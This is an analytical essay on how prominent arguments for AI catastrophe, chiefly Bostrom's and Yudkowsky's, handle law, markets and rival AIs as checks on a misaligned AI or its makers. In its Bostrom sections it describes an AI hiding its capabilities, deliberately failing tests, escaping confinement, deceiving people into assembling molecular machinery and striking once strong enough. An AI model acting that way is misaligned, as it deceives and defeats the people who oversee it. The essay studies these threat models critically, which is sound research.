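# How the best-known arguments for AI catastrophe treat law, markets and rival AIs

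## The step from a misaligned AI to human disempowerment

Since the early 2000s, some philosophers and AI researchers have argued that an advanced AI could permanently disempower humanity, taking the world's important decisions out of human hands and perhaps killing everyone in the process. The AI in these arguments is usually *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Four writers produced much of the best-known work. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the case in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made it mainly in essays. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote a long report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague, published a scenario, *Without specific countermeasures*,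 in July 2022.

An AI with bad goals does not necessarily cause a catastrophe. Many people have bad goals, but most never rule anyone, partly because other people and institutions stop them. An *external check* is anything outside an AI system's own goals that could stop it, or its makers, from doing great harm. The main candidates are law, markets and rival AI systems, all of which have to fail for humanity to lose control.

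### The bare argument and its gap

Without its supporting detail, the argument runs like this:

1. A very capable AI can have almost any final goal.
2. For most final goals, power is useful.
3. So a very capable AI with unintended goals would seek power.
4. So humanity permanently loses control.

Premise 1 is the *orthogonality thesis* from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A system could excel at all of these and care only about calculating the digits of pi. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, and doesn't predict which goals real systems will have. Its role in the argument is to counter the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent machine would become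 kind on its own.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that an AI able to threaten humanity would need a richer sort of intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its own goals, and that such a system would not keep an arbitrary goal. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reply that there are vivid historical examples of people who threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way.

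Premise 2 is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such AIs to drivers who are heading for different places but almost all have to stop for fuel.

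The move from 2 to 3 is less secure than it looks, and the philosopher David Thorstad has written two papers on it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often conflate. The weakest is that power would help most agents reach their goals. A stronger one is that most agents would pursue power. The argument depends on the strongest, that most agents would pursue power to a degree which, "if successful", would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad gives the example of money, which would serve many of Thorstad's goals. Thorstad still would not rob a bank, even with no risk of arrest, because Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

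Misalignment also comes in degrees. There is decent evidence that the mild kind occurs. Bales and colleagues describe a system that researchers rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, and it steered in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. But Thorstad points out that an AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is also misaligned, and nobody needs to fear such an AI.

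Thorstad's objection concerns the agent itself. The bank example stipulates that there are no police, and the words "if successful" similarly assume away whatever might stop the AI. Even if Thorstad is wrong and a misaligned AI would go after as much power as it could get, step 4 does not follow. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends a version of premise 2 but notes that the argument for catastrophe needs two further claims. The first is that developers cannot be confident of having trained the tendency out before they release the system. The second is that a superhuman power-seeker would be catastrophic. The most direct way to show this is to argue that the AI would probably succeed, that its success would disempower humanity, and that this would be a catastrophe in itself. Tarsney also mentions that the AI might do the damage on the way to power, for instance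 by wiping people out so that they cannot threaten it later; that attempt would also have to succeed.

So the argument needs a further premise between 3 and 4: *nothing outside the AI stops it*.

Suppose a homeowner hires a thoroughly dishonest contractor who would happily take the homeowner's savings, since more money would help him get whatever else he wants. He still doesn't get them, because he cannot open the account, a court can make him repay what he overcharged, and another builder in town will gladly tell the homeowner what the job should have cost. Perhaps all of these protections could fail if the contractor could forge any signature, vanish before the hearing and buy up the other builders. But whether he could do so depends on how his powers compare with the town's, which no amount of evidence of his dishonesty can establish.

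One check that holds is enough to stop a given attempt. The pessimists still have an advantage, because permanent disempowerment needs to happen only once, so some check has to hold every time, against every dangerous system, for as long as people keep building them.

Philosophers differ over where to put the step from misalignment to disempowerment in the argument. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Müller and Cannon criticise a version with two premises. The first includes the step: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, "and it would be out of human control". A university seminar's reconstruction, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, has a separate premise, called "superpower", that the AI has the mental and physical means to bring any resources on earth, including humans, under its control. One of Carlsmith's six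 premises is that the power-seeking grows until it disempowers humanity altogether, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also separates disempowerment from power-seeking. Bales and colleagues ask why a power-seeking AI would actually obtain power, and offer three answers. It might be far better than people at the skills that bring power. There might soon be a great many such systems, because software is easy to copy. And people might hand power over, as an army does when it gives an AI control of its drones.

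The first two answers, like the seminar's "superpower", describe how strong the AI side would be; the third is a little different. Whether that strength would be enough depends on the opposition, and there is very little about the opposition at this step. An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), makes a similar complaint about mathematical models of power-seeking. Thorstad argued that anyone who finds a path by which an AI could threaten humanity must also show that people could not easily close it. The paper had technical fixes in view, but I see no reason to exempt legal or commercial ones.

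External checks also bear on step 3, because a sensible agent will not try for what it cannot get. Bostrom conceded in 2012 that the presence of other powerful AIs complicates the reasons for seeking resources, in ways nobody yet fully understood. A latecomer whose rivals already hold everything may have nothing to gain by expanding. In a related formal result, Tarsney finds that the general usefulness of power often fails to predict what an agent will choose, because many of its options cannot be ranked by how much power they bring. The prediction improves for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. A check can therefore work by deterrence, without a fight. Its weakness is that it leaves the AI's goals unchanged. Bostrom warns in the same 2012 paper that an AI which cooperates because cooperation serves its goals would turn on people as soon as it expected to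 do better without them.

### Law, markets and rival AIs

Law works partly through liability, which makes whoever caused a harm pay for it and so gives companies a reason to avoid it. Regulation sets conditions, such as tests or a licence, that a company must meet before it may sell or run a system. Neither is very effective without enforcement through inspectors, fines, court orders and, ultimately, police who can switch off a data centre.

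Markets rely on people's freedom to switch to another seller. Customers can drop a product that misbehaves, insurers can raise the price of cover or refuse it, and competitors can win customers by selling something safer. Catastrophe would be bad for business, as Bales and colleagues observe, so even a company that cares only about profit has a motive to invest in safety. But they also observe that competition between companies, and between governments, rewards speed and may lead them to neglect safety. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on whether buyers and insurers can tell a safe system from one that only looks safe.

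Rival AIs could help prevent human disempowerment by detecting behaviour that human overseers would miss, or by finding and closing security holes before an attacker could exploit them. They could also hold enough resources of their own that no one system could overpower the rest. All this assumes that the rivals are roughly equal in ability and do not join forces. When Bales and colleagues worry about sheer numbers of AIs, they have cooperating AIs in mind. If the same AIs competed, they would limit one another's power.

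Whether comparable rivals exist at all depends a good deal on the *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorts takeoffs by length. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, long enough for governments to try one policy after another and negotiate treaties. A moderate one lasts months or years, and people would have to make do with the institutions they already had. A fast one is over in minutes, hours or days, possibly before anyone notices, so everything rests on earlier preparations. Bostrom expresses the speed as a fraction:

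rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the AI takes over its own design, optimization power grows with the AI's ability, and the takeoff tends to speed up.

A fast takeoff would probably put one project far ahead of the rest, perhaps with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. A slow takeoff would more likely produce a *multipolar scenario*, in which several AI systems or groups hold comparable power. Rival AIs could then act as a check on one another, but this would not necessarily protect humans.

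### Checks on the makers and checks on the AI

Any of these checks can act at two points. A *check on the makers* acts on the people who build or deploy a system, as when a regulator refuses a licence or an insurer refuses cover. A *check on the AI* acts on the system's attempts to gain power, as when a bank freezes the account that a runaway system has been using to rent computers.

Bostrom draws a similar distinction between two "principal–agent problems", the economists' term for problems that arise when one party appoints another to act on its behalf. The first is between a project's sponsor and the scientists it employs, and ordinary methods such as background checks, auditors and independent monitors apply to it. The second is between the project and the superintelligence it builds, and Bostrom thinks it will require new techniques. The first problem is narrower than the question of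 checks on AI's makers, since scientists can serve their sponsor faithfully while the sponsor endangers everyone else. But the contrast also applies to that broader question. Because societies have long practice in holding people to account, a writer can be fairly hopeful about restraining AI companies while giving courts and markets no chance against a superintelligence.

Evidence about checks on AI companies often has little bearing on checks on the AI itself, and vice versa. To the objection that regulation and the profit motive will keep dangerous systems off the market, Bales and colleagues reply that if misaligned behaviour is hard to foresee before release, well-meaning developers and regulators may lack the tools to prevent disaster. This is a good reason to doubt checks on companies, because the threat of a fine cannot make a company avoid a danger it does not see. But it leaves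 open whether anyone could contain the system once it began to misbehave. Conversely, even if no court could restrain an AI, a court might have been able to stop the company developing it a year earlier.

### Four ways to treat a check

A writer who concludes that humanity loses control has dealt with each check in some way, even if only by leaving it out. There are four ways to do this, shown here with invented examples.

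- The writer argues that the check fails: "A court needs weeks to issue an order, and the system can copy itself abroad in an hour."
- The writer sets the check aside by a stated assumption: "Suppose that no government steps in before the system goes on sale."
- The writer folds it into another premise, usually one about superior capability: "The system outthinks every human, so it takes control."
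- The writer does not mention it: "The system wants steel for paperclips, and soon the world has no other use for steel."

If a writer argues that a check would fail, readers can dispute the argument, such as its claims about how fast courts can move. If the writer only assumes the failure, the conclusion is conditional, and a reader who expects governments to step in can accept the whole story without being alarmed. Folding, which treats the failure of the checks as part of the AI's superior ability, is the hardest to judge. It may be sound, since some level of ability would presumably defeat any opposition, and a writer who has established that level need not go through the institutions one by one. But "outthinks every human" doesn't specify whether the opponent is a single judge or a whole society with capable AI tools of its own, or whether anyone could have intervened before the system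 got so far. If a check isn't mentioned, the writer may have overlooked it, thought its failure obvious or dealt with it elsewhere. A writer may also argue against one check and never mention another in the same text.

How much a gap in an argument matters depends on what the writer set out to do. Carlsmith set out to give a complete argument for catastrophe, with a probability on each premise, so a missing step would be a serious fault. He also says that he focuses less than some on extremely rapid progress or on one actor coming to dominate the world, which makes it harder for him to dismiss rivals by assuming they would be far behind. Cotra's argument is conditional. She asks where the most straightforward route to transformative AI, training one powerful model on a wide range of difficult tasks with human feedback, would lead if nobody took special precautions. For a scenario of this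 kind, she needs to state her assumptions clearly and describe a believable course of events within them, but she does not need to prove that the assumptions will hold.

Yudkowsky may cover in one essay what he omits from another, so it is fairer to judge his work as a whole. Bostrom had a whole book, with chapters on controlling superintelligence and on worlds with several superintelligences, so a reader can reasonably expect him to have argued the point. He acknowledges in the preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong, and that he has likely overlooked considerations important enough to overturn some or all of his conclusions.

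## Bostrom's "Superintelligence": a lead that rivals and law cannot contain

Of the three checks, rival AIs get the most space in *Superintelligence*. In chapter 5 Bostrom asks whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage. If so, rivals could no longer check it, and he thinks law and markets would fail too, since courts and customers cannot constrain an agent that nobody can resist. Most of his case therefore depends on how the leading project's head start compares with the length of its takeoff.

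### The lead and the length of the takeoff

A fast takeoff favours a single leader because the first project will almost certainly complete its takeoff before the next project begins its own. In a slow takeoff, several projects would probably be taking off at the same time, with none ever far enough ahead to overwhelm the others. Bostrom thinks a moderate takeoff could produce either outcome.

To estimate the likely length of a lead, Bostrom looks at six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The second country was 49 months behind with the atomic bomb and about 36 months behind with the hydrogen bomb. The gap was 4 months for both satellites and intercontinental missiles, and 1 month for human spaceflight. The longest gap was 60 months, for missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. Leads used to be far longer (China kept the secret of silk for over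 two thousand years), but he treats a few months to a few years as typical of modern strategic technologies. That is longer than a fast takeoff but shorter than a slow one.

Six races are a small sample, and the dates when each country first succeeded may be a poor measure of how much power it gained. The Soviet Union put a person into space a month before the United States, but this did not bring it close to dominance.

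Bostrom notes that followers can erode a lead by copying the leader's ideas, and that a government can tax a dominant company, seize it or break it up under anti-monopoly law. He replies to the point about copying that a follower who drops too far behind may be unable to use the leader's advances, much as a cyclist who loses touch with the pack loses its shelter from the wind. He adds that human organisations leak because their employees have interests of their own, whereas the parts of an AI system could be perfectly loyal, leaving no disgruntled engineers for competitors to recruit. He does not explain at this point why a government would fail to break up the leader.

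The value of a six-month lead depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If it lasts two weeks, the leading project reaches strong superintelligence, far beyond the combined intellect of humanity, more than five months before its rival reaches even the human level, which makes the rival practically irrelevant. If it lasts five years and progress is steady, the rival begins its own takeoff when the leader is a tenth of the way through and is nine tenths of the way through when the leader finishes, so it would be a serious opponent.

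But Bostrom expects progress to speed up after the *crossover*, the point after which most of the system's improvement comes from its own work. In his example, the takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead then finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover. This gives the leading project a decisive strategic advantage, even though the two takeoffs overlap.

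This arithmetic generalises. The leader finishes before the follower reaches the crossover whenever the lead is longer than the final stretch, from crossover to superintelligence. The time before the crossover drops out, because both projects have to go through it. With a six-month lead, and counting in months from the moment the leader reaches human level:

| Takeoff | Final stretch | Leader reaches superintelligence | Rival reaches crossover |
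|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | a few days | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| One year (Bostrom's example) | 3 months | 12 | 15 |
| Five years, same proportions | 15 months | 60 | 51 |
| Five years, sudden finish | 3 months | 60 | 63 |

So a five-year takeoff can keep the rival in the race only if the last part is also slow. By the definitions in chapter 4, it is still a moderate takeoff.

The formula assumes that the lead stays at six months until the end, which is uncertain. Katja Grace (2014) pointed out in *Superintelligence 7*, a session of an online reading group on the book, that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world. That suggests the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the leader at that stage. A laggard with access to the same advances might well catch up.

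Comparing two companies' latest products is also not enough to measure the lead. Companies may keep their strongest models to themselves, and the lead that matters is the one at the start of the takeoff, which could be larger or smaller than today's. If that lead is a few months, then judging by the table, the dangerous case is a final stretch shorter than that.

### From a decisive lead to a singleton

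A project that could dominate the world might choose not to. If it does dominate, the result is what Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton need not be a tyranny, since a democratic world government would count, as would a set of global norms with effective enforcement.

Bostrom's test case is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell, John von Neumann and others advocated launching or threatening a first strike. The government instead proposed the Baruch plan of 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin expected to lose every vote and turned it down. It isn't clear that the Americans could have dominated the world anyway. A participant in Grace's reading group noted that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much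 of its territory, army and industry to Germany, so the loss of a few cities might not have crippled it. Bostrom says only that the United States "may have had" a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to get one.

Bostrom gives several reasons why people with such a lead hold back, and he doubts that these reasons would apply to an AI. One is that extra resources matter less to people the more they already have. A state will not risk all its territory for a ten percent chance of expanding it tenfold. An agent that valued every acre equally would be indifferent to that bet, and would accept it at eleven percent. People also refuse to do certain things whatever the payoff, and they hesitate to take irreversible steps because revolutions often disappoint the people who start them. An AI might have no such scruples and might foresee the consequences more clearly.

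Conspirators also have trouble trusting one another. Suppose a hundred people could seize power, and sixty of them could then shut out the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then shut out the remaining twenty-five, and so on. Each of the hundred therefore has a reason to uphold the existing rules, but an AI that is a single unified agent lacks that reason. Finally, conquest is destructive. A nuclear war would have been almost unthinkably so, but a power with a large enough technological lead might disarm everyone else at the press of a button, without hurting anybody.

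This is a good argument that an AI *could* lack the restraints that human powers have had. How likely it is to lack them depends on its goals and how its makers built it. Bostrom accordingly concludes only that these considerations make it more likely that a superintelligent power would use its advantage to form a singleton.

### A takeover without opponents

In chapter 6, Bostrom describes how a superintelligence might take over the world, stipulating that it has no peers yet. Researchers build a system that can improve itself, at first with a good deal of their help. It becomes better at AI design than they are, and its abilities grow rapidly. It then prepares in secret, hiding how capable it has become. It talks or hacks its way out of confinement, raises money, and hires or tricks people into doing physical work. When it no longer needs secrecy, it strikes, perhaps with a weapon it has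 already spread around the world in undetectable quantities. The strike would eliminate humans and any of their automated systems that could resist intelligently.

In Bostrom's account, institutions are mostly things for the AI to use. It buys computing power and labour on the market, and it might hijack political processes or manipulate financial markets. In a version he takes from Yudkowsky, the AI works out how to design proteins, emails a DNA order to a laboratory, and gets someone to mix the vials that arrive, by payment or deception. The mixture forms crude molecular machinery, which builds better machinery. No bank queries a payment and no laboratory refuses an order, although a law requiring laboratories to screen orders would apply at that step. Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on the details, since a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any human could. That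 is reasonable, but it makes the scenario hard to test, because blocking one route doesn't show that the others are blocked.

Bostrom's argument relies heavily on how he defines six "superpowers" that a superintelligent AI might have: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He defines each relative to the competition. An AI has the hacking superpower only if it outclasses the security experts, and the economic one only if it substantially exceeds the productive capability of the rest of civilisation combined. An AI with all six is therefore, by definition, already too capable for banks, police forces and rival firms to contain. The takeoff argument addresses whether any AI would get that far ahead of everyone else combined.

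The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that greater intelligence might not bring that much power, in a review that the reading group took up in *Superintelligence 8*. He argued that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without any spectacular gain in power. Perhaps the difference between a superintelligence and us would be like the difference between an elephant and a mouse.

Participants in the same session also argued about an AI that only trades shares. One worried that it could end up with a very large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets for good before they tolerated that, and buyers would have to sign on paper in person. Bostrom's scenario does not allow for a losing institution changing the rules in this way, though governments could do so only if they noticed in time.

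### Why nobody might step in

Bostrom expects that a state which saw a takeoff coming on its territory would try to nationalise the project, and that worried political leaders might regulate or outlaw civilian work in sensitive areas. He is less sure that governments would see it coming. He wrote in 2014 that AI research requires only a personal computer, and that a secret project could pass for ordinary software development. Industry might lobby against the people raising the alarm, or the subject might get such a bad name that officials avoided it. Politicians might not listen even if the intelligence agencies got it right, and he points out that it took an extraordinary effort by several physicists to get the American atomic bomb project started.

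The remark about personal computers is out of date. Companies now train the leading models in large data centres full of specialised chips, and Bostrom thought that projects with a lot of physical capital would be easier to monitor. This makes law a more promising check on the makers than it looked in 2014. But nationalising a project does not make it safe, because a misaligned system stays misaligned when a ministry takes it over.

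In chapter 8, Bostrom admits it might seem incredible that society would not shut down a reckless project in time, then tells a story of how that could happen. AI systems come to drive trucks and control military drones, and there are accidents. Some people call for tighter regulation, others for smarter systems. The smarter systems arrive and accidents become rarer, so the lesson seems to be that smarter AI is safer AI. Then a group of researchers builds a more general system and tests it in a closed environment, where its behaviour gets steadily more reassuring as its intelligence grows. The alarmists have been wrong for years, and whole industries and careers depend on going ahead. The researchers proceed after performing some safety rituals that don't slow them down.

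A misaligned AI would pass the same tests. In what Bostrom calls the *treacherous turn*, an AI cooperates while it is weak, because good behaviour is useful to it whatever its goals are, and strikes without warning once it is strong enough that human opposition would make no difference. It might deliberately fail some of the harder tests to hide how capable it has become. It might even malfunction and let the engineers terminate it, if the lesson they drew would lead them to trust a successor with similar goals. The turn can also happen without any early plotting. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy does good work for years, until it is clever enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably.

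Regulators barely figure in the chapter 8 story. People call for regulation, but the industry has the momentum, and the story never shows an agency enforcing a rule that fails. Its argument extends easily to regulators and insurers, though. An agency that licensed systems on their record would make the same mistake as the researchers, and so would an insurer that set its prices by past claims. The treacherous turn is therefore a strong argument against every check that treats good behaviour as evidence of safety. It is much weaker against a rule that ignores behaviour, such as a cap on the computing power that anyone may use for training.

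Whether the AI turns on humans also depends on the takeoff. It turns only when it expects to win, so it never turns if other powers stay strong enough to defeat it.

### Social integration

Bostrom discusses law as a check on the AI itself mainly in chapter 9, under *incentive methods*. These put an agent in a situation where it does best for itself by serving someone else's interests. Bostrom compares a superintelligence to a billionaire's charitable foundation, which can become more powerful than its founder. Whatever its goals, the foundation has reason to obey the law and treat its staff acceptably, because otherwise it might face fines or closure. *Social integration* is the hope that an AI would behave acceptably for the same reasons.

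Bostrom objects that social integration "presupposes a balance of power". He argues that legal and economic sanctions cannot restrain an agent with a decisive strategic advantage, so nobody should rely on social integration in a fast or moderate takeoff where the winner takes all. The inference is sound, since a fine deters an agent only if someone can collect it. But this means he never assesses law independently of rivals. In his argument, courts fail because rivals have already failed, for reasons he gives in chapter 5.

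Law can also help create a balance of power. Anti-monopoly rules, compulsory licensing of discoveries and limits on computing power might keep rival projects closer in capability. Bostrom comes close to this point when he says that, unless the takeoff is slow, several AIs may reach similar capabilities only if someone deliberately synchronises the projects during the takeoff. A regulator or treaty organisation would be an obvious choice to do this.

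Bostrom considers social integration a poor solution even where a balance of power exists. He remarks that a foundation whose mission came from a random word generator would not threaten the species but would be a wasted opportunity, as would a law-abiding AI that cared only about paperclips. This is a large concession, because the risk of extinction makes the rest of the book alarming, and here his remaining objection to a single misaligned AI is that it uses its resources badly.

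The project could also reward and punish the AI itself. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants secret strings of numbers, which its makers hand over one at a time and can destroy if it rebels. With the right design, almost all the value lies in the next string. An AI that saw a 2 percent risk of losing that string by rebelling, and less than 1 percent by cooperating, would cooperate. But it might not trust its makers to hand over the strings, and they might be unable to judge whether its work was in their interest. If the AI was not confined, it could probably take the strings. Like public law enforcement, this private form fails once the AI is stronger than those who enforce the rules.

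### When several AIs share power

Chapter 11 is about worlds in which no project gets a decisive lead. Bostrom starts from an economy with little regulation and strong property rights, where cheap digital minds arrive fairly rapidly. He associates this model mainly with the economist Robin Hanson. Some of these minds might be *emulations*, software copies of human brains. Bostrom assumes that property law holds and asks what happens to people under it.

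If machines can do virtually any job better and more cheaply than people, wages fall to the cost of running a machine, which could be well below what a person needs to survive. Bostrom compares people to horses, whose number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. A few jobs might remain where customers preferred a human performer or craftsman.

Unlike horses, people own property. Wages make up about 70 percent of world income, and owners of capital receive the other 30 percent. If machines did all the work, nearly all income would go to owners of capital, and the total would be so much larger that even a small pension fund could become a fortune. Many people own nothing, and about 30 percent of Danes and Swedes report negative wealth. But Bostrom thinks a government under human control could tax the new wealth, and that a single country could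 support everyone on earth with no greater share of its income than many countries now spend on foreign aid.

Human influence would probably still shrink. If people have not solved the problem of controlling their AIs, a machine that is both skilled and rich can invest better than a person who is only rich. In an invented example, people and machines each begin with half of all wealth, and human wealth grows by 20 percent a year while machine wealth grows by 30 percent. After twenty years people are 38 times richer, but they own 17 percent of the total. Bostrom accepts that, with secure property rights, human wealth could grow in absolute terms "even if we completely fail to solve the control problem".

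This sentence will probably surprise anyone who knows only the takeover story, because it means that misaligned AI need not leave people destitute if property law keeps working. But the law would have to keep protecting people as they became a small and unproductive minority. Bostrom warns that the more efficient machines might find ways, legal or otherwise, to transfer human wealth to themselves, and that they could do so very quickly by human standards. He doesn't estimate how likely this is.

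Competition also offers no protection to those who fall behind. Software can be copied in minutes, so a population of digital minds could quickly grow until each earned only enough to keep running. Employers might delete tired workers at the end of the day and start fresh copies in the morning. Humans who lived on their savings could also multiply until they were desperately poor. At the extreme, competition might favour minds with no consciousness, leaving a thriving economy with nobody to benefit from it.

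So rivalry by itself offers people little protection in this chapter. It stops one AI from ruling the others, but humans depend on their property to stay fed, and perhaps on a government that is still willing to tax on their behalf. Bostrom also considers whether a multipolar world would later merge into a singleton.

### How much rests on a fast takeoff

The main objection is that the checks fail only if one project gets far ahead of the rest. Bostrom admits that a takeoff within hours, or even within years, would have no precedent outside myth and religion. He expects one anyway, partly because the last steps may be easy. One missing insight might be all that holds AI back. A machine that had reached human level without reading much could absorb a huge library within weeks. And once an AI was doing most of the work of improving itself, each improvement would help produce the next.

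Grace, in *Superintelligence 6*, called the case for a relatively fast takeoff one of the most controversial arguments in the book and did not think it held. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued earlier over whether a single local project could outgrow the world, and Carlsmith later declined to assume that one could. A system might also have jumped ahead by reaching human level and then quickly reading a large body of text it had not seen before. That route now looks mostly closed, because developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the beginning.

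In a comment on Grace's session on chapter 5, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. If its productivity rose a thousandfold, he noted, the team would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and a ten-thousandfold rise would give it only a modest fraction of world output. He also thought a dominant firm was significantly more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions. He made an exception for abrupt changes in what matters. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the world, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent. Without such rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

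Bostrom's best defence is his own example of the one-year takeoff, where a late acceleration turns an ordinary lead into a decisive one. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) went further in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, using historical analogies to argue that even gradual progress could leave one project dominant. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a later defence of that position, explains why no country became dominant in this way during the Industrial Revolution. Spies and imitators had decades to take ideas from an entire economy. In an AI takeoff, a single company could hoard its ideas, and outsiders would have only a few years or months to steal or copy them.

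The same review acknowledges that a company that hoards its innovations gives up the money from selling them and may lose to competitors who sell. *Superintelligence* hardly discusses this kind of market check. The check would be weaker if investors would fund the company through years of secrecy, or if the company could make money from its AI without revealing how it worked.

A leader might also need less than half the world's resources. In the discussion of chapter 5, one participant cited Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires with a few hundred men each. Others objected that the Spaniards had many local allies. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them.

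These replies show that a takeoff of a few days is not necessary. They still depend on something that keeps rivals from catching up, whether a very rapid final stretch or unusually good secrecy, and both are disputable. The more gradual the progress and the more easily ideas spread, the more the argument depends on chapter 11, where the dangers to people are real but much less certain.

### Which checks the book argues against

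Bostrom argues at length that rival AIs would fail as a check if the takeoff is fast or speeds up near the end. In the takeover scenario he excludes them by assumption, which is reasonable because the chapter builds on the previous one. In chapter 11 he supposes that they survive and gives reasons to think they would not protect people.

Bostrom also argues that law would fail as a check on the AI, but only in a few sentences that assume the AI has a decisive advantage. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, the seminar reconstruction, has no separate premise about law. Its nearest premise is that attempts to limit what a superintelligence can do are unreliable, because it would see ways to affect the world that people miss. Bostrom's own argument against social integration is that sanctions need a balance of power, which is a different claim and easier to dispute.

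Bostrom only partly makes the case that law cannot restrain the makers of a superintelligence. He gives good reasons why governments might notice too late or trust a misleading record, but he does not show that they would, and he expects them to act if they are convinced. His later work relies more on existing law. In a 2025 paper on open global investment, he proposed that companies develop advanced AI within a framework set by government, while investors around the world buy shares in them. The proposal depends heavily on corporate law and on protection from expropriation. These laws restrain companies and states, but a shareholders' vote would no more control a dominant superintelligence than would the sanctions he dismissed in 2014.

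*Superintelligence* gives markets the least attention. It mostly assumes that the AI's superior ability would overcome any check they place on it, since an AI with the economic superpower could outproduce everyone who might refuse to deal with it. The book barely considers markets as a check on the AI's makers. It properly discusses imitation by competitors, but insurance, liability and the loss of customers play almost no part in the chapters that make the case for catastrophe.

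## Yudkowsky on one fast-growing AI and on several at once

Bostrom's story of an AI that orders DNA by email comes from Yudkowsky, and the two agree about most of what a superintelligence could do once it was far ahead. Yudkowsky has changed his view a lot on what people should do before then. In 2008 he thought a worldwide halt to AI development was nearly impossible, and hoped that one careful team would build a safe system before anyone built a dangerous one. By 2026 he was arguing that only international law could prevent extinction, though he has never thought law was likely to restrain the AI itself.

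### A rule that one defector can break

Yudkowsky (2008) explained the earlier view in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a book on catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. The chapter sorts plans for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. A *local* plan needs enough talent and money in one place to complete a task. A *majoritarian* plan needs most of a large group, such as a legislature or the world's governments, to go along with it. A *unanimous* plan fails if even one small group refuses.

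Yudkowsky generally prefers local plans because they are easier. He says that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but vastly easier than pushing through a worldwide political change. Political movements take decades and need luck, and they look more successful in history books than they are because the books concentrate on the ones that won.

Whether the easier plan would be enough depends on the technology. In one of the milder cases Yudkowsky considers, no single AI can do catastrophic damage, and a majority of friendly AIs can protect people from an unfriendly minority. Ordinary law is then useful, because a legislature could require researchers to report how they plan to keep their systems friendly and could penalise those whose AIs cause harm. Some researchers would still make mistakes, but people would survive them, much as societies survived their criminals before anyone had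 nuclear or biological weapons. In the chapter, legal checks on AI makers and rival AIs' checks on one another can both work, depending on how much harm one AI can do.

The condition fails if there is a *first-mover effect*, in which the first AI to pass some threshold, perhaps the ability to keep improving itself unaided, determines what happens to everyone. Yudkowsky's precedent is humans, who have all the technology even though chimpanzees are only slightly behind them in evolutionary terms. If the first such AI is unfriendly, it can wipe people out, and a law that 99 projects in 100 obey gives no protection from the one that doesn't. If the first is friendly, it can stop hostile AIs from appearing, so one team could solve the problem for everybody, provided it got an extremely difficult piece of engineering right on the first attempt.

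Yudkowsky also describes a hopeless case, which he considers unlikely, where one hostile AI can destroy humanity despite the efforts of friendly ones, but no AI can stop people from building more. Safety would then require every project to succeed for ever, which he compares to dealing cards from a deck and hoping never to turn up the ace of clubs. He also says halting a technology tends to need an "impossible unanimous strategy".

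Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence more likely than not, and planned for a first mover. He argued that this was also the safer bet. Preparations for a sharp jump would still be useful if AI grew slowly, because people could switch to laws and majorities later, whereas a plan that relied on slow growth would fail catastrophically if there was a jump. But by his own account political movements take decades, so people who waited to see how fast AI was growing before building legal institutions might run out of time even if growth was slow.

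The chapter discusses checks on the AI itself only briefly. A mind running a million times faster than a human brain would do more than 19,000 years of thinking in a week. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI takes about a week to obtain molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom. After that, it doesn't need robot armies, blackmail or "subtle economic coercion". Courts and markets play no further part in the scenario because the AI no longer needs anything that people could withhold.

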